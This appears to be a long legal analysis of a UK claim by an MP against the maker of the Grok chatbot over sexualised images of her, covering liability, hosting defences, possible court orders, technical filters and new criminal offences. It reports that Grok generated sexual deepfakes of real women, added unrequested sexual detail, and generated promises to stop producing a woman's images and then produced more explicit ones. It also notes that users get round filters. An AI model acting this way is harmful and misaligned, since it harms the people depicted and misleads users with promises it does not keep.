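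SpaceXSI could use *Amstrad* to answer any argument based on the number of sexualised images Grok made. Amstrad was not liable even though misuse was widespread and the people responsible were hard to sue. The comparison is weaker for what happened after the sale, because Amstrad played no part in its buyers' copying, whereas Grok received each request and carried it out.

### Helping with somebody else's wrong

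The rule about authorising comes from copyright legislation, which Asato is not relying on. If the court found that a user had misused her private information and that SpaceXSI had only helped, she would need to establish accessory liability, which is liability for assisting or procuring someone else's wrong. The press has not reported that she pleads it, though Mr Justice Saini left that possibility open in the TalkTalk case.

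A person can become an accessory by procuring the wrong, which means inducing, inciting or persuading somebody to commit it, or by sharing a common design with the wrongdoer. In *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), conservation activists had attacked a company's tuna cages in the Mediterranean, and the company sued a British charity that had helped raise money for the campaign. The Supreme Court held that an accessory of the second kind must give more than trivial help, as part of a shared plan to do the acts that amount to the wrong. The charity was not liable because a majority of the judges thought its contribution was too small.

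SpaceXSI's contribution to a Grok picture is clearly not too small to count, so the company would argue that it shared no plan with a stranger who wanted to degrade an MP. *Amstrad* supports this argument too. In *Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc v British Phonographic Industry Limited*, an earlier round of the same dispute, the Court of Appeal held in 1985 that Amstrad was not jointly liable with buyers who infringed copyright, even assuming that it knew and intended that they would.

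An accessory must also know the essential facts that make the act wrongful, whether they procured the wrong or joined in a common design. According to Clyde & Co (2024), the UK Supreme Court held this unanimously in *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024). The owner of the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trade marks had sued a company that sold clothes with the words "Santa Monica Polo Club" and pictures of polo players. The owner won, as No5 Chambers' *Lifestyle Equities CV v Ahmed* (2024) recounts, and the lower courts also ordered the company's directors, a brother and sister, to account for profits. Although a company can infringe a trade mark without knowing it, the directors could not be accessories unless they knew the essential facts.

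Hogarth Chambers (2024) observed that the judgment does not explore the full extent of those "essential facts". For a sexual picture of Asato, they would presumably include that she was a real woman who had not consented. SpaceXSI could say that nobody at the company knew about her picture until she complained, though Asato could reply that the company knew what users were doing to women in general.

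The most recent English decision suggests that this reply may not be enough. In *Roadget Business Pte. Ltd v Whaleco UK Limited* (2026), the fashion retailer Shein sued the marketplace Temu in the High Court because sellers on Temu had used Shein's product photographs. Mrs Justice Bacon rejected the copyright claims in August. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Shein v Temu* explains that Temu would have known that some of its sellers' photographs might infringe copyright, but that this general knowledge did not make it liable. Temu's terms prohibited infringing uploads, it had a complaints process, and infringement was not inevitable on its site, whereas it had been on some file-sharing services.

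SpaceXSI's terms also ban some of these pictures, and the company says it removed the ones that broke its terms. But Temu's sellers supplied the photographs, whereas Grok made the pictures of Asato. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, one of the critical questions in the Temu case was whether an operator "played an active role" in the unlawful content. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, contrasts the Temu ruling with *Louboutin v Amazon* and *Montres Breguet v Samsung*, which established that platform operators can sometimes be responsible for what third parties do on their platforms.

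Accessory liability would therefore be difficult for Asato to establish. She needs it less for the pictures that @grok posted, because she can argue that the company published those itself. It matters more for a picture that a user made in the app and chose to share.

### Search results that nobody at Google wrote

The sentence about prompts in SpaceXSI's defence has a close parallel in the High Court's *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation* (2009), the libel case about Google. Metropolitan sold distance-learning courses, including Train2Game, a course for aspiring computer game developers. Users of an American web forum started a thread headed "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger", using Metropolitan's old name. Metropolitan complained that anyone who searched Google for the course saw those words in the third and fourth results.

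Mr Justice Eady held that Google had only facilitated the extracts, not published them, partly because its search ran automatically. He also called it "fundamentally important" that Google "has no role to play in formulating the search terms".

SpaceXSI could say much the same about prompts. But if its system rewrote users' requests, as Asato alleges, the company had a role in formulating the words that produced the pictures. Although the rewriting was automatic, Eady J relied both on Google's search being automatic and on Google not choosing the search terms. SpaceXSI might be able to rely only on the first.

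Eady J also noted that a person with a genuine complaint would, at least in theory, have a remedy against whoever put the original article on the web. A Grok picture is usually based on an innocent photograph, with no earlier sexual image to complain about. The user who asked for the picture is a possible defendant, but Grok did not merely find a picture that the user had already made.

The judge compared Google to a library catalogue. The compiler of an ordinary catalogue is not responsible for what the books contain, but one who adds a summary repeating an allegation of corruption might be. Google differed from that second compiler because no person had chosen the words in its extracts. SpaceXSI could argue that nobody chose the details of Grok's pictures either. That argument is stronger in libel, where Eady J required "knowing involvement" in publishing the words, than in privacy, where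 the High Court has accepted that a misuse can be unintentional.

### Who controlled Stable Diffusion's pictures

Only one of these cases, the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), is about generative AI. Getty licenses photographs and watermarks the copies it displays online with its name or that of its iStock brand. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on pictures from the web, including some of Getty's. It sometimes produced new pictures with a version of the watermark, often garbled.

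Getty also claimed that some of the generated pictures infringed its copyright. It dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced those pictures, so the court never decided who copies a photograph when a prompt leads a model to reproduce it. A German court faced a similar issue over song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*.

That left Getty's trade mark claim as the main dispute over outputs. Getty had to prove that Stability itself had "used" its marks, which under the CJEU's case law requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the act. Several technology companies had avoided liability under that test. Google had only let advertisers choose brand names as keywords, eBay had displayed its sellers' offers, and Amazon had stored perfume for another seller. Stability said its position was similar because the user controlled the model.

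Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this. When she questioned Stability's barrister, he accepted that he had overstated his case by saying the user was completely in control. She also accepted the evidence of an expert witness, Professor Farid, that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control but never complete control. Farid said that with an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, "at some point I push a button and I lose control", whereas in the photo editor Photoshop the user places every pixel.

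SpaceXSI's comparison between Grok and a photo editor has the same problem. When a user asks for a bikini, Grok, not the user, draws the bikini, the body and the pose.

Joanna Smith J found that Stability controlled much that the user did not. It was responsible for the training data, and on its own services it checked the prompts and the finished pictures. One of its witnesses described software that looked for celebrities' names in prompts and changed the prompts where necessary. The judge said that calling the model a tool was "not a complete description", and she rejected as unsustainable the submission that "all the actions" were the user's. Stability told users in its terms that they were wholly responsible for their pictures, but she held that this would not mean Stability lacked control, even if users had read and remembered the terms.

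### How the version and the method of supply mattered

People could use Stable Diffusion on Stability's DreamStudio website, connect their own software to it through a service for developers, or download the model and run it on their own computers. The judge found that Stability had more control over pictures made through its own services, since people who downloaded the model could change its code and train it further.

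Responsibility for the earliest versions was complicated because the model grew out of work by university researchers in Germany. Stability took responsibility for those versions when it offered them through its own services. From version 2 onwards, Stability itself chose the data, trained the models and wrote the code that people downloaded. The judge refused to treat users as wholly responsible for the output, even when they ran these later models on their own computers.

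Grok most resembles DreamStudio. SpaceXSI cannot shift responsibility to a university laboratory, and on the reported facts the people who targeted Asato did not download anything or retrain a model. The company would have a better argument if someone else had altered a copy of its model and was running it independently.

### The watermarks that nobody wanted

*Getty* still helps SpaceXSI somewhat. Both sides in that case agreed that no relevant user would want a watermark, because it spoils the picture, so it was hard to say that users controlled when one appeared. Many of the people who asked Grok for sexual pictures of Asato got what they wanted, which makes it easier to argue that they controlled the result.

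Joanna Smith J drew this distinction herself. Stability quoted Getty's own barrister, who had told the Court of Appeal that when users prompt a model to produce child sexual abuse material, they, not Stability, commit the offence. The judge accepted this but called it "not the full story", because watermarks, unlike pornography or violent images, may appear even when the user has not tried to generate them. She thought whether an ordinary user felt responsible for a picture might depend on whether they had deliberately sought it.

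SpaceXSI could rely on that passage for content the user requested. But the barrister was talking about criminal responsibility and the judge about how consumers see a trade mark, so she did not decide that a developer is not liable in civil law for a picture the user wanted. For content that Grok added, *Getty* supports Asato's case. If Grok pulled up her clothing in the video without being asked, that detail is much like the watermark, except that it did far more harm.

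### A narrow win and the appeals

Getty did not win much. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes infringement in "specific and quite limited instances" of watermarks from early versions of the model. The judge dismissed the claim that Stability had harmed or exploited the reputation of Getty's marks, and declined to rule on the related claim of passing off.

She was also strict about evidence. She put aside one picture with a very clear Getty watermark because it came from experiments for the litigation, and nothing showed that an ordinary user's prompt had produced anything so clear. Asato has an advantage because she complains of pictures that users made. Tests that other people ran on Grok may help her less than the prompts behind those pictures.

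In December 2025, the same judge refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark findings because she saw no real prospect of success (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, High Court, 2025). By her summary, Stability's main grounds disputed her findings about activity in the UK and about how consumers see watermarks. Stability does not seem to have directly challenged her view that users lacked complete control. It could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*.

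The judge dismissed Getty's separate copyright claim that the model itself is an "infringing copy" of its photographs, but gave Getty permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns the meaning of a phrase in copyright legislation, so the result is unlikely to affect what the judge said about prompts.

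### From trade marks to privacy

The findings about control in *Getty* should apply fairly well to Asato's case, because an image generator works in much the same way whether its output infringes a trade mark or a person's privacy. SpaceXSI would find it hard to persuade another High Court judge that a prompt gives the user complete control. But that judge would not have to follow *Getty*, and Asato would still have to prove what SpaceXSI controlled in Grok, because Joanna Smith J made her findings on evidence about a different product.

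The legal conclusion is less certain to carry over to privacy law. In trade mark law, a business "uses" a sign when it uses it in its own commercial communication, and the judge asked whether an ordinary consumer would see a link between the picture and Getty. Privacy law has no such test, and a video of a sexual assault can hurt Asato whether viewers attribute it to Grok, X or an anonymous user.

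The two kinds of "use" overlap. The "active behaviour" that the CJEU requires for trade marks is similar to the "positive action" that Saini J required in *Warren* for misuse of private information. A judge who thinks that Stability acted when its model put a watermark on a picture could readily think that SpaceXSI acted when Grok altered a photograph of Asato and posted it. In both cases a machine produced the result without anyone at the company choosing it. *Getty* is therefore a useful answer to the argument that an automatic act is the user's alone.

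For data protection, the judgment deals more with the means of processing than with its purpose. Stability controlled how its model made pictures, and the judge found that it did so for commercial gain, but a processor may do that too.

### Comparing Grok with the earlier tools

| Case | Who ran the tool | Where the disputed material came from | Result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amstrad* | The buyer | The recording that the buyer copied | Not liable |
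| *Designtechnica* | Google | Somebody else's web page | Not liable |
| *Shein v Temu* | Temu | Photographs that sellers uploaded | Not liable |
| *Getty* | Stability, or a user who downloaded the model | The model | Liable for some watermarks |
| Asato's claim | SpaceXSI | Grok, usually starting from a photograph the user chose | Undecided |

SpaceXSI operates Grok, so it cannot present itself as a manufacturer whose involvement ended with a sale. Its best reply is that Google and Temu also operated their services and still won, which is a good answer to any suggestion that operating a service is enough for liability. But the source of the material seems to have mattered more than who ran the system. Google and Temu were passing on material that other people had written or uploaded. Stability's model had generated the material itself, and Stability could not shift all the responsibility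 to users, even for models that users ran themselves.

The company is therefore probably most vulnerable on whether Grok adds content of its own. Grok draws a body that was not in the photograph, whereas a cassette recorder adds nothing to the song and Google's extract added nothing to the forum post. SpaceXSI could reply that the user asked for that body in general terms and Grok only supplied the detail. That is reasonable for a plain bikini picture, but the argument gets weaker with each sexual detail the user did not request.

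The company also kept control after releasing Grok, as its decision to restrict the pictures in January shows. SpaceXSI could answer with *Daimler*, one of the CJEU cases that Stability cited. A garage that was no longer an authorised Mercedes-Benz dealer tried to remove online advertisements that described it as one. The CJEU held that the garage was not using the trade mark if the website ignored its express instructions. SpaceXSI could say that people who made pornographic pictures with Grok were likewise defying its rules.

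In *Daimler*, however, an independent business kept the advertisements up, and the garage had no power to remove them. SpaceXSI owns Grok and set the rules that the users broke. If Grok's system prompt was as permissive as Asato alleges, Grok did not break its instructions when it made the pictures. The comparison would be stronger if a user got round a serious safeguard, or if users spread a picture on other websites after SpaceXSI had removed it.

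SpaceXSI's position is strongest on knowledge. Amstrad was not liable even assuming it knew what its buyers would do, and Temu's general awareness of infringement was not enough. If Asato has to show that the company was an accessory, she will probably need to prove that it knew about pictures of her, or at least about facts much closer to her case than the total number of sexualised images. The position changes once a publisher receives a complaint about particular material. Before then, she does better to argue that SpaceXSI committed the wrong itself, as Stability did when it unintentionally infringed Getty's marks.

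Grok also has many lawful uses. People ask it questions and edit holiday photographs with it, and nobody has published the share of its image requests that were sexual or concerned people who had not agreed. *Amstrad* suggests that a product with lawful uses does not become unlawful merely because many people misuse it. Asato can answer that her complaint is only about one function, the sexual alteration of real people's photographs, for which lawful uses are much harder to name. SpaceXSI could point to adults who edit pictures of themselves or who have the subject's permission.

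Amstrad's recorder could not distinguish between a song its owner had written and one that belonged to a record company, whereas Grok can read a request and refuse it. SpaceXSI can fairly say that no software could tell from a short request whether the woman in the picture had agreed. But the company, not the user, decided what Grok should do when her agreement was uncertain.

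## Removing some of the images, and the order to prevent new ones

SpaceXSI says that it took down the images of Asato that broke its terms, and that she is not entitled to an order preventing new ones. Unlike the removals, the order would cover images that nobody has requested yet, so the company could adapt its argument about users and say that it cannot promise how Grok will respond to new prompts.

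### What came down, and who took it down

Claims Journal identifies only one removed item, the chloroform video, and gives no date or total for the removals. AWO said in June that it had secured the removal of the offending images, so some must have come down within about five months. The company says it allowed other images to stay up.

SpaceXSI could delete the @grok account's replies itself if it controls the account, as Asato says. A picture that a user shared from the app is in the user's own post on X, which normally only the user or X can delete. If SpaceXSI means that it removed those pictures too, it either asked X to do so or has some power over other people's posts there. That power would make it harder for SpaceXSI to blame X for any images that stayed online.

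AWO set up a takedown service in June, and Audibert told Computer Weekly that it had received a "substantial number" of inquiries. She said much of what other victims had reported to X never came down or "took ages", and that xAI was not very responsive either. Lawyers' letters worked better, though often only after several rounds. Audibert acts for Asato, and people tend to approach a law firm after ordinary reporting has failed, so her account cannot show how X handles a typical complaint.

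Research on racist posts suggests that the way a victim reports a post to X affects how X responds. In May the think tank British Future reported 30 posts that used a racial slur against Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, and X refused to act on most of them. According to DESIblitz's *British Future reported 33 posts containing the P-word*, X generally acts only when somebody reports a post as illegal under the UK's Online Safety Act, and then usually hides it only from people in the UK. PoliticsHome's *X Accused Of Failing To Remove Racist Abuse Despite New Ofcom Commitments* (2026) describes a separate X tool for reporting content that is illegal in the UK. X promised Ofcom, the communications regulator, that it would take an average of no more than 24 hours to review hate and terrorist posts reported through the tool.

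That promise does not cover sexual deepfakes, and nobody has reported that X hid the pictures of Asato from British users instead of deleting them. If X did that, people abroad could still see them. Asato wants the company to delete every copy.

### The hosting defence

Quick removal can protect a company that stores other people's material. Under regulation 19 of *The Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002* (2002), a service that stores "information provided by a recipient of the service" does not have to pay damages for storing it if the service did not know that it was unlawful and was unaware of facts that would have made this apparent. Once the service learns either of these things, it keeps the protection only if it quickly removes the material or blocks access to it.

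The press has not reported that SpaceXSI relies on this defence. To rely on it, the company would have to show that a user "provided" the pictures.

The company could point out that the regulation does not require the user to have created the material. People upload photographs that somebody else took, and the website storing them can still use the defence. SpaceXSI could say that a user who supplied a photograph and a request likewise provided the resulting image.

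That reading is strained. Asato is complaining about the picture that Grok made and gave back to the user, not about the company storing the photograph and few words the user gave it. Requesting a picture is different from providing it. The argument would be even weaker for any part of the video that Grok added without being asked.

The defence fits X much better. When a user shares a Grok picture from the app, X stores something its user provided. When @grok posts a picture, X's user is the account itself, so if SpaceXSI controls the account, SpaceXSI provided the picture and X stored it. In that case, X could struggle to meet another condition in regulation 19, that the user was not acting under the host's authority or control, because SpaceX owns both companies. But Asato's claim names only the maker of Grok.

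Even if a judge accepted that users provided the pictures, the defence would cover only liability for storing them, not for making or posting them. It also protects a company only from damages, other financial remedies and criminal penalties. Regulation 20 preserves the right to ask a court for an order to stop an infringement, so the defence would not prevent the order Asato wants.

Courts disagree about whether a host can use the defence against a data protection claim. Northern Ireland's Court of Appeal accepted in *CG v Facebook Ireland* (2016) that it could. In *Russmedia*, the CJEU held that the website could not rely on the equivalent EU rule to avoid its duties under the GDPR. Neither decision binds the High Court in London.

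### What changes after a complaint

In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal considered what a host must do after a complaint. Payam Tamiz had complained about anonymous comments on a blog hosted by Google's Blogger service. The court thought Google arguably became a publisher of the comments if it left them up after having a reasonable time to act on his complaint. It compared Google to a golf club that leaves a defamatory notice on its wall. But Tamiz lost, because Google's possible liability covered only the short period before the blogger removed the comments, and few people had probably read them in that time.

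*Tamiz* is a libel case, but its reasoning could help Asato with pictures that a user made and shared, if SpaceXSI had the power to remove them. She needs *Tamiz* less for pictures posted by @grok, because she can argue that SpaceXSI published those from the start.

The result in *Tamiz* also shows why a company benefits from acting quickly. If SpaceXSI removed a picture within hours of a complaint, before many people had seen it, a claim based only on the company leaving it up would be worth very little.

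In deciding whether a host actually knew about unlawful material, a judge must also consider whether the complaint included the material's location and the reason it was unlawful. A post that says "I did not consent" may not identify any particular picture, but a lawyer's letter listing the addresses of 20 posts does. SpaceXSI could still reply that it knew about the pictures it left up but not about anything unlawful, because sensible viewers would see that the pictures were fictitious. Its hosting defence for those pictures would therefore depend largely on its privacy argument.

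Deleting a picture may reduce the damages for publishing it, but the company would still have to justify making it and showing it before the deletion. Deleting a post also does not remove copies that viewers saved or shared elsewhere. If the company ignored clear complaints, its delay in removing the images could support Asato's claim for aggravated damages.

Article 17 of the UK GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in several situations, including when a controller has processed it unlawfully, with exceptions for matters such as freedom of expression. SpaceXSI's terms, which it can change at any time, cannot change that right or determine which pictures it had to remove.

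### The court's power to order changes

Asato requests an order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, headed *Compliance orders*. The court must first be satisfied that somebody has infringed her rights under data protection law. It "may" then order a controller, or a processor acting for that controller, to take specified steps or refrain from them, and it can set a deadline. Because this power is discretionary, the judge can refuse an order even if Asato proves an infringement.

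Even if SpaceXSI persuaded the court that users were the controllers, it could still face an order, because section 167 also covers processors. The court could make one if a user infringed Asato's rights and Grok altered the photograph on that user's behalf. Such an order would be best suited to deleting that user's pictures. A ban on what Grok does for future users would be harder to justify, because they would be different controllers and have not yet infringed anything. An order covering all of Grok's users therefore depends largely on showing that SpaceXSI is itself a controller.

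The wording Asato wants may be too vague. "Effective and permanent technical measures" describes a result, whereas section 167 refers to steps specified in the order. In *Redland Bricks v Morris* (1969), a company's digging had caused a neighbour's land to slip, and a judge ordered the company to take "all necessary steps" to restore the land's support. The House of Lords cancelled that part of the order, partly because it did not specify what the company had to do. The case was not about section 167, but a judge is likely to want more precise wording from Asato too, because breaking a court order can be contempt of court.

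Press accounts also differ on how much she wants Grok to stop doing. According to JURIST, the order would stop Grok generating any images of her, while MLex and Claims Journal refer to "manipulated images". The difference is important for an MP because a ban on every image would cover a newspaper's harmless illustration and a cartoonist's joke about her voting record. A ban on sexualised images would allow both and be much easier for a judge to justify, but it would not cover the picture with the swastika.

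### Whether anyone can guarantee the result

SpaceXSI's strongest practical objection is probably that nobody can predict what users will type. Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, told PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that effective safeguards are "really difficult" to build and that users find creative ways around them. She said she could not see how Grok's own safety systems work, but she criticises Grok and has no obvious reason to excuse the company.

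A judge could require SpaceXSI to install particular safeguards, test them against an agreed set of requests and fix any failure within a fixed time, all of which the company can do without knowing what users will type. The difficulty of predicting what users will type is a good reason not to demand perfection. It would be harsh to hold the company in contempt whenever one ingenious user got a single picture past its filters.

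Grok's makers have also made claims that are hard to reconcile with this objection. In the Dutch case over Grok's images, Jahangir reports, xAI argued both that Grok could no longer generate child sexual abuse material and that a 100 per cent guarantee was technically impossible. Both claims could be true if "no longer" means "not by any method we know of". But the court doubted the companies' assurances because somebody had made a prohibited video on the day the companies wrote to Offlimits denying that this was possible.

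A chatbot's promise to stop making images is no substitute for a technical measure, because a language model can generate the promise without changing any setting that would carry it out. Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk and is suing xAI in the US, told CBS that Grok generated replies acknowledging that she did not consent and promising to stop producing images of her. It then made more of them, and they became more explicit.

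### Blocking a known image and blocking a new one

The nearest English precedent is *Mosley v Google* (2015). In 2008 Max Mosley, then head of world motor sport's governing body, won £60,000 from the *News of the World* over its story and pictures of a private sex party. Google removed the web addresses he reported from its search results, but the same pictures kept appearing at other addresses, so he asked the High Court to make Google block the pictures themselves.

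Google asked Mr Justice Mitting to dismiss Mosley's data protection claim without a trial. He refused, holding that the claim had a realistic prospect of success. Both sides accepted that Google could block individual images without disproportionate effort or expense, as it already did with child sexual abuse images. They then settled, so no judge decided whether Mosley was entitled to the order.

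Systems of this kind usually turn a known picture into a short digital fingerprint and compare every new file with it. A well-designed fingerprint can still match after the picture is resized or slightly altered. SpaceXSI could use this to stop people uploading the existing pictures of Asato to Grok, and X could use it to stop people reposting them. The companies would need to make the fingerprints before deleting the pictures, and SpaceXSI would have to keep copies for the trial, so "delete every copy" cannot sensibly mean deleting them all immediately.

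*Mosley* is much less useful to Asato for preventing new pictures. A fingerprint works only for a picture that already exists, and each picture Grok makes is new. To block new ones, the company would have to recognise the person or the kind of request, which makes mistakes more likely than matching fingerprints does.

### The practical options

SpaceXSI could combine several measures:

| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
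|---|---|---|---|
| Block her name in image requests | "Jess Asato in a bikini" | A reply to her photograph that says only "her"; misspellings | Refuses harmless pictures too |
| Fingerprint known pictures | Existing fakes and familiar source photographs | Any new photograph or new fake | Low |
| Recognise her face | New photographs and new fakes | Unusual angles, poor likenesses | Checks other people's faces as well |
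| Refuse sexual edits of any real person | Most of the bikini pictures, and the video | Degrading pictures that are not sexual | Refuses adults who have consented |
| Stop editing photographs of people | Nearly every edit | Pictures made from her name alone | Removes a popular feature |

Blocking her name is easy. The High Court heard in *Getty* that Stability AI already had software that looked for celebrities' names in prompts. But the simplest way to target Asato in January was to reply to her photograph without typing her name. The company could check which account had posted the photograph, but that would not help once somebody else had reposted it.

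Face recognition covers more cases, but to stop using Asato's data, SpaceXSI would have to keep a mathematical description of her face and search for it in the photographs people submit. Article 9 of the UK GDPR treats such biometric data as sensitive when a company uses it to identify somebody. This is awkward but manageable in Asato's case, because she could give explicit consent for her own face.

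The larger problem is that the system can only determine that a photograph shows another woman by measuring that woman's face and comparing it with Asato's. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2019), the High Court held that police who scanned a crowd for wanted people were processing the biometric data of everyone they scanned, even though their system deleted the data almost immediately when there was no match. SpaceXSI could fairly say that Asato's order would make it process the biometric data of millions of people who have not agreed.

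The software would also make more mistakes as more people joined the list. Suppose that Grok receives a million photographs a day, each showing one face, and that the software wrongly matches a stranger to a listed person once in 100,000 comparisons. With only Asato on the list, it would make about ten mistakes a day. With 10,000 people on the list, it would wrongly match about 95,000 photographs a day, nearly one in ten. These figures are invented, but the list could realistically grow, since Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* noted signs that other people were preparing similar claims.

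Refusing sexual edits of all real people avoids most of these problems. The software has to detect whether the source is a photograph of a person and whether the result is sexual, but it does not have to identify the person. Asato would get the protection that matters most to her, and so would women who cannot afford to sue. Face recognition would add protection mainly against pictures that are degrading but not sexual, such as the one with the swastika, where her legal case is weakest.

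The companies say they have already done something like this. In a letter quoted in the Dutch ruling that Offlimits published, their lawyers wrote that "stringent technical safeguards" had restricted pictures of real people in revealing clothing worldwide since at least 20 January. If that is right, SpaceXSI can hardly argue that such a measure is impossible or that it could apply only in Britain. But it could argue that Asato no longer needs an order. Asato could reply that Grok still produced sexualised pictures when Reuters tested it in early February, but those tests are now ten months old, and a judge would want to know how Grok behaves at the time of the trial.

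A permanent order about particular code would soon be out of date, because the software changes every few months and a filter that works on today's image model may fail on its replacement. The court could instead require SpaceXSI to repeat the agreed tests before releasing each new model, and let either side return to court if circumstances change.

Asato also wants the company not to train Grok on her data. SpaceXSI could leave photographs labelled with her name out of future training, but finding unlabelled ones would again mean recognising her face. Removing what an existing model has learned is much harder, and the only sure method is to retrain it without the data, at great expense. A training ban would also do little to prevent the pictures she complains about, because an image editor can put her in a bikini using a photograph supplied by a user, even if the editor was never trained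 on pictures of her. The ban would help mainly against requests that give only her name, where the model has to rely on what it has learned about her appearance, unless the system can look up a photograph.

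## How UK criminal law and regulators divide responsibility between user and provider

Asato's claim is civil, so the judge will not decide whether anybody committed a crime. SpaceXSI could still cite the criminal law in its favour, because Parliament recently made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult, and the obvious offenders are users. But Parliament has also made it an offence to supply tools for making such images, and the Online Safety Act 2023 puts separate duties on platforms such as X.

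| Rule | Who has to obey it | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing of intimate images without consent | Anyone who shares them | 31 January 2024 |
| Duties on illegal content | Platforms such as X | 17 March 2025 |
| No creating of fake intimate images without consent | Anyone who creates them | 6 February 2026 |
| No requesting of such images | Anyone who asks for them | 6 February 2026 |
| No supplying of tools for making them | Makers and suppliers | 29 June 2026 |

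Only the first two rules applied in January 2026, when users asked Grok for the images of Asato.

### Creating an image and requesting one

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added the offences of creating and requesting non-consensual intimate images to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Parliament passed it in the summer of 2025, but the government brought these offences into force only after the outcry over Grok, according to *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin.

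Section 66E makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that they do. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person, who must appear to be an adult in an intimate state. Altering a real photograph counts if the result shows something intimate or a person that the original did not. Section 66F makes it an offence to intentionally request such an image, even if nobody makes it. A user could therefore be guilty even if Grok refused the request.

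The test in section 66E is whether the picture looks like a photograph, regardless of whether anybody believes the scene happened. That is awkward for SpaceXSI's argument that obviously fictitious pictures cannot invade Asato's privacy, since Parliament seems to have thought a fake could do serious harm without deceiving anyone.

Many of the pictures of Asato might fall outside the offence. The definition of an intimate state in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* has an exception for things "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", which may cover the bikini pictures because people wear bikinis on beaches. The pictures with the swastika and in the kitchen do not sound intimate. The video of the assault is much more likely to fall within the offence, though a court would have to look at exactly what it shows.

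### Who "creates" the image when a user instructs Grok

It is less clear which of the two offences a person commits by typing a request into Grok, because the Act has no general definition of "creating" an image.

One view is that the user creates the picture and Grok is only the means, as a photo editor would be. The offence requires intention, and the user is the only human being who intended that particular picture. The government's notes on the requesting offence, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025), fit this view. Their examples include a person answering an offer to make intimate images with a specific request, and people posting a request on a large online forum or voting in a poll. In each case people are asking other people, not software, which suggests that officials did not have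 chatbots in mind. But Parliament did not endorse the notes, and they cannot settle what the Act means.

The other view is that the user only requests the picture and somebody else creates it. Section 66F covers requests that a user directs to "a particular person or persons" or makes available to people generally. Grok is not a person, but a company is one in law, so a court could treat the prompt as a request to SpaceXSI. A post tagging @grok might also qualify because anyone on X can read it. On this view SpaceXSI created the picture, but it would be guilty only if a prosecutor could prove that it did so intentionally. If the company said it believed Asato had consented, the court would consider any steps it took to find out, and an instruction to "assume good intent" barely counts as one.

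A user faces the same maximum sentence for requesting an image as for creating one. Computer Weekly reports that the first conviction under the new law came in June. The man had uploaded pictures of women and a child to an AI platform to put them in sexually explicit scenarios. It is not clear from the report whether prosecutors charged him with creating images or requesting them.

SpaceXSI would prefer the first view, but it would help the company little in Asato's case. Even if the user "created" the picture under section 66E, the company could still have processed Asato's personal data in making it, and data protection law does not require the company to have intended the result.

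Neither view works well when Grok adds content the user did not request. For example, a user might ask for an ordinary bikini picture and get a topless one. If the bikini picture would not have been intimate, the user did not intentionally create or request an intimate image. SpaceXSI probably did not intend one either, so perhaps nobody committed either offence. Because the offences may not cover such a user, it would be odd to conclude from them that users answer for everything Grok makes.

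A person who helps somebody else commit the creating offence can also be guilty of it. The Act mentions "aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring" when it gives courts the power to confiscate the images. Parliament ruled out a separate charge of encouraging or assisting only for the requesting offence. SpaceXSI could therefore be an accomplice in principle, but a prosecutor would have to prove that it knew enough about what the user was doing. Asato would face much the same difficulty with accessory liability in civil law.

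### How Asato can use an offence that came too late

Making the January pictures was not an offence under section 66E, because the section was not yet in force. JURIST nevertheless reports that Asato's claim invokes the section, though JURIST does not explain how.

Asato could most naturally use section 66E to support the compliance order, which concerns pictures that Grok might make in future. If making a particular picture is now a crime, it is very hard to see how a company could have a lawful basis for using her data to make it. She could also cite the section on the privacy claim, as evidence that people can reasonably expect others not to make such images of them. This would be fair within limits, but a judge would have to be careful not to apply the offence indirectly to what happened in January.

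Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in January. If the video counts as an intimate image, whoever shared it intentionally and without her consent may have broken the law. If a user posted the video from the app, that user shared it. If @grok posted it, the person responsible for sharing it could be either the user who tagged the account or the company that runs it, much as in the civil claim.

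### Supplying a tool for making intimate images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 66I, under which it is now an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a ...". A "thing" includes a program or a service, so a company that runs its model on its own computers can commit the offence without giving anybody a copy.

The wording of section 66I is broader than Computer Weekly's description, which limits the offence to tools "specifically designed" to create fake sexualised images and would exclude a general chatbot. The test is whether a reasonable person, having regard to all the circumstances, would consider that the company supplies the thing for creating such images. That need not be its only use, or even its main one. Under the Act's parallel offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, supplying a thing is a crime only if somebody made or adapted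 it for creating abuse images. Section 66I has no such condition for suppliers, so it may be easier to apply to a general product.

SpaceXSI would have a good argument that a reasonable person would not regard Grok as a whole in this way, because it has many lawful uses. But a prosecutor could choose a narrower "thing", such as the image editor or "spicy mode". The employee's post that the mode "can do nudity" would then be one of the circumstances. The post would not be conclusive, because the offence concerns only real people and the mode can also make pictures of people who do not exist.

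The defence in section 66I requires a supplier to prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make intimate images without consent. Proving that a user wrote the prompt is not a defence. The offence would make little sense if it were, because someone other than the supplier will usually request the picture.

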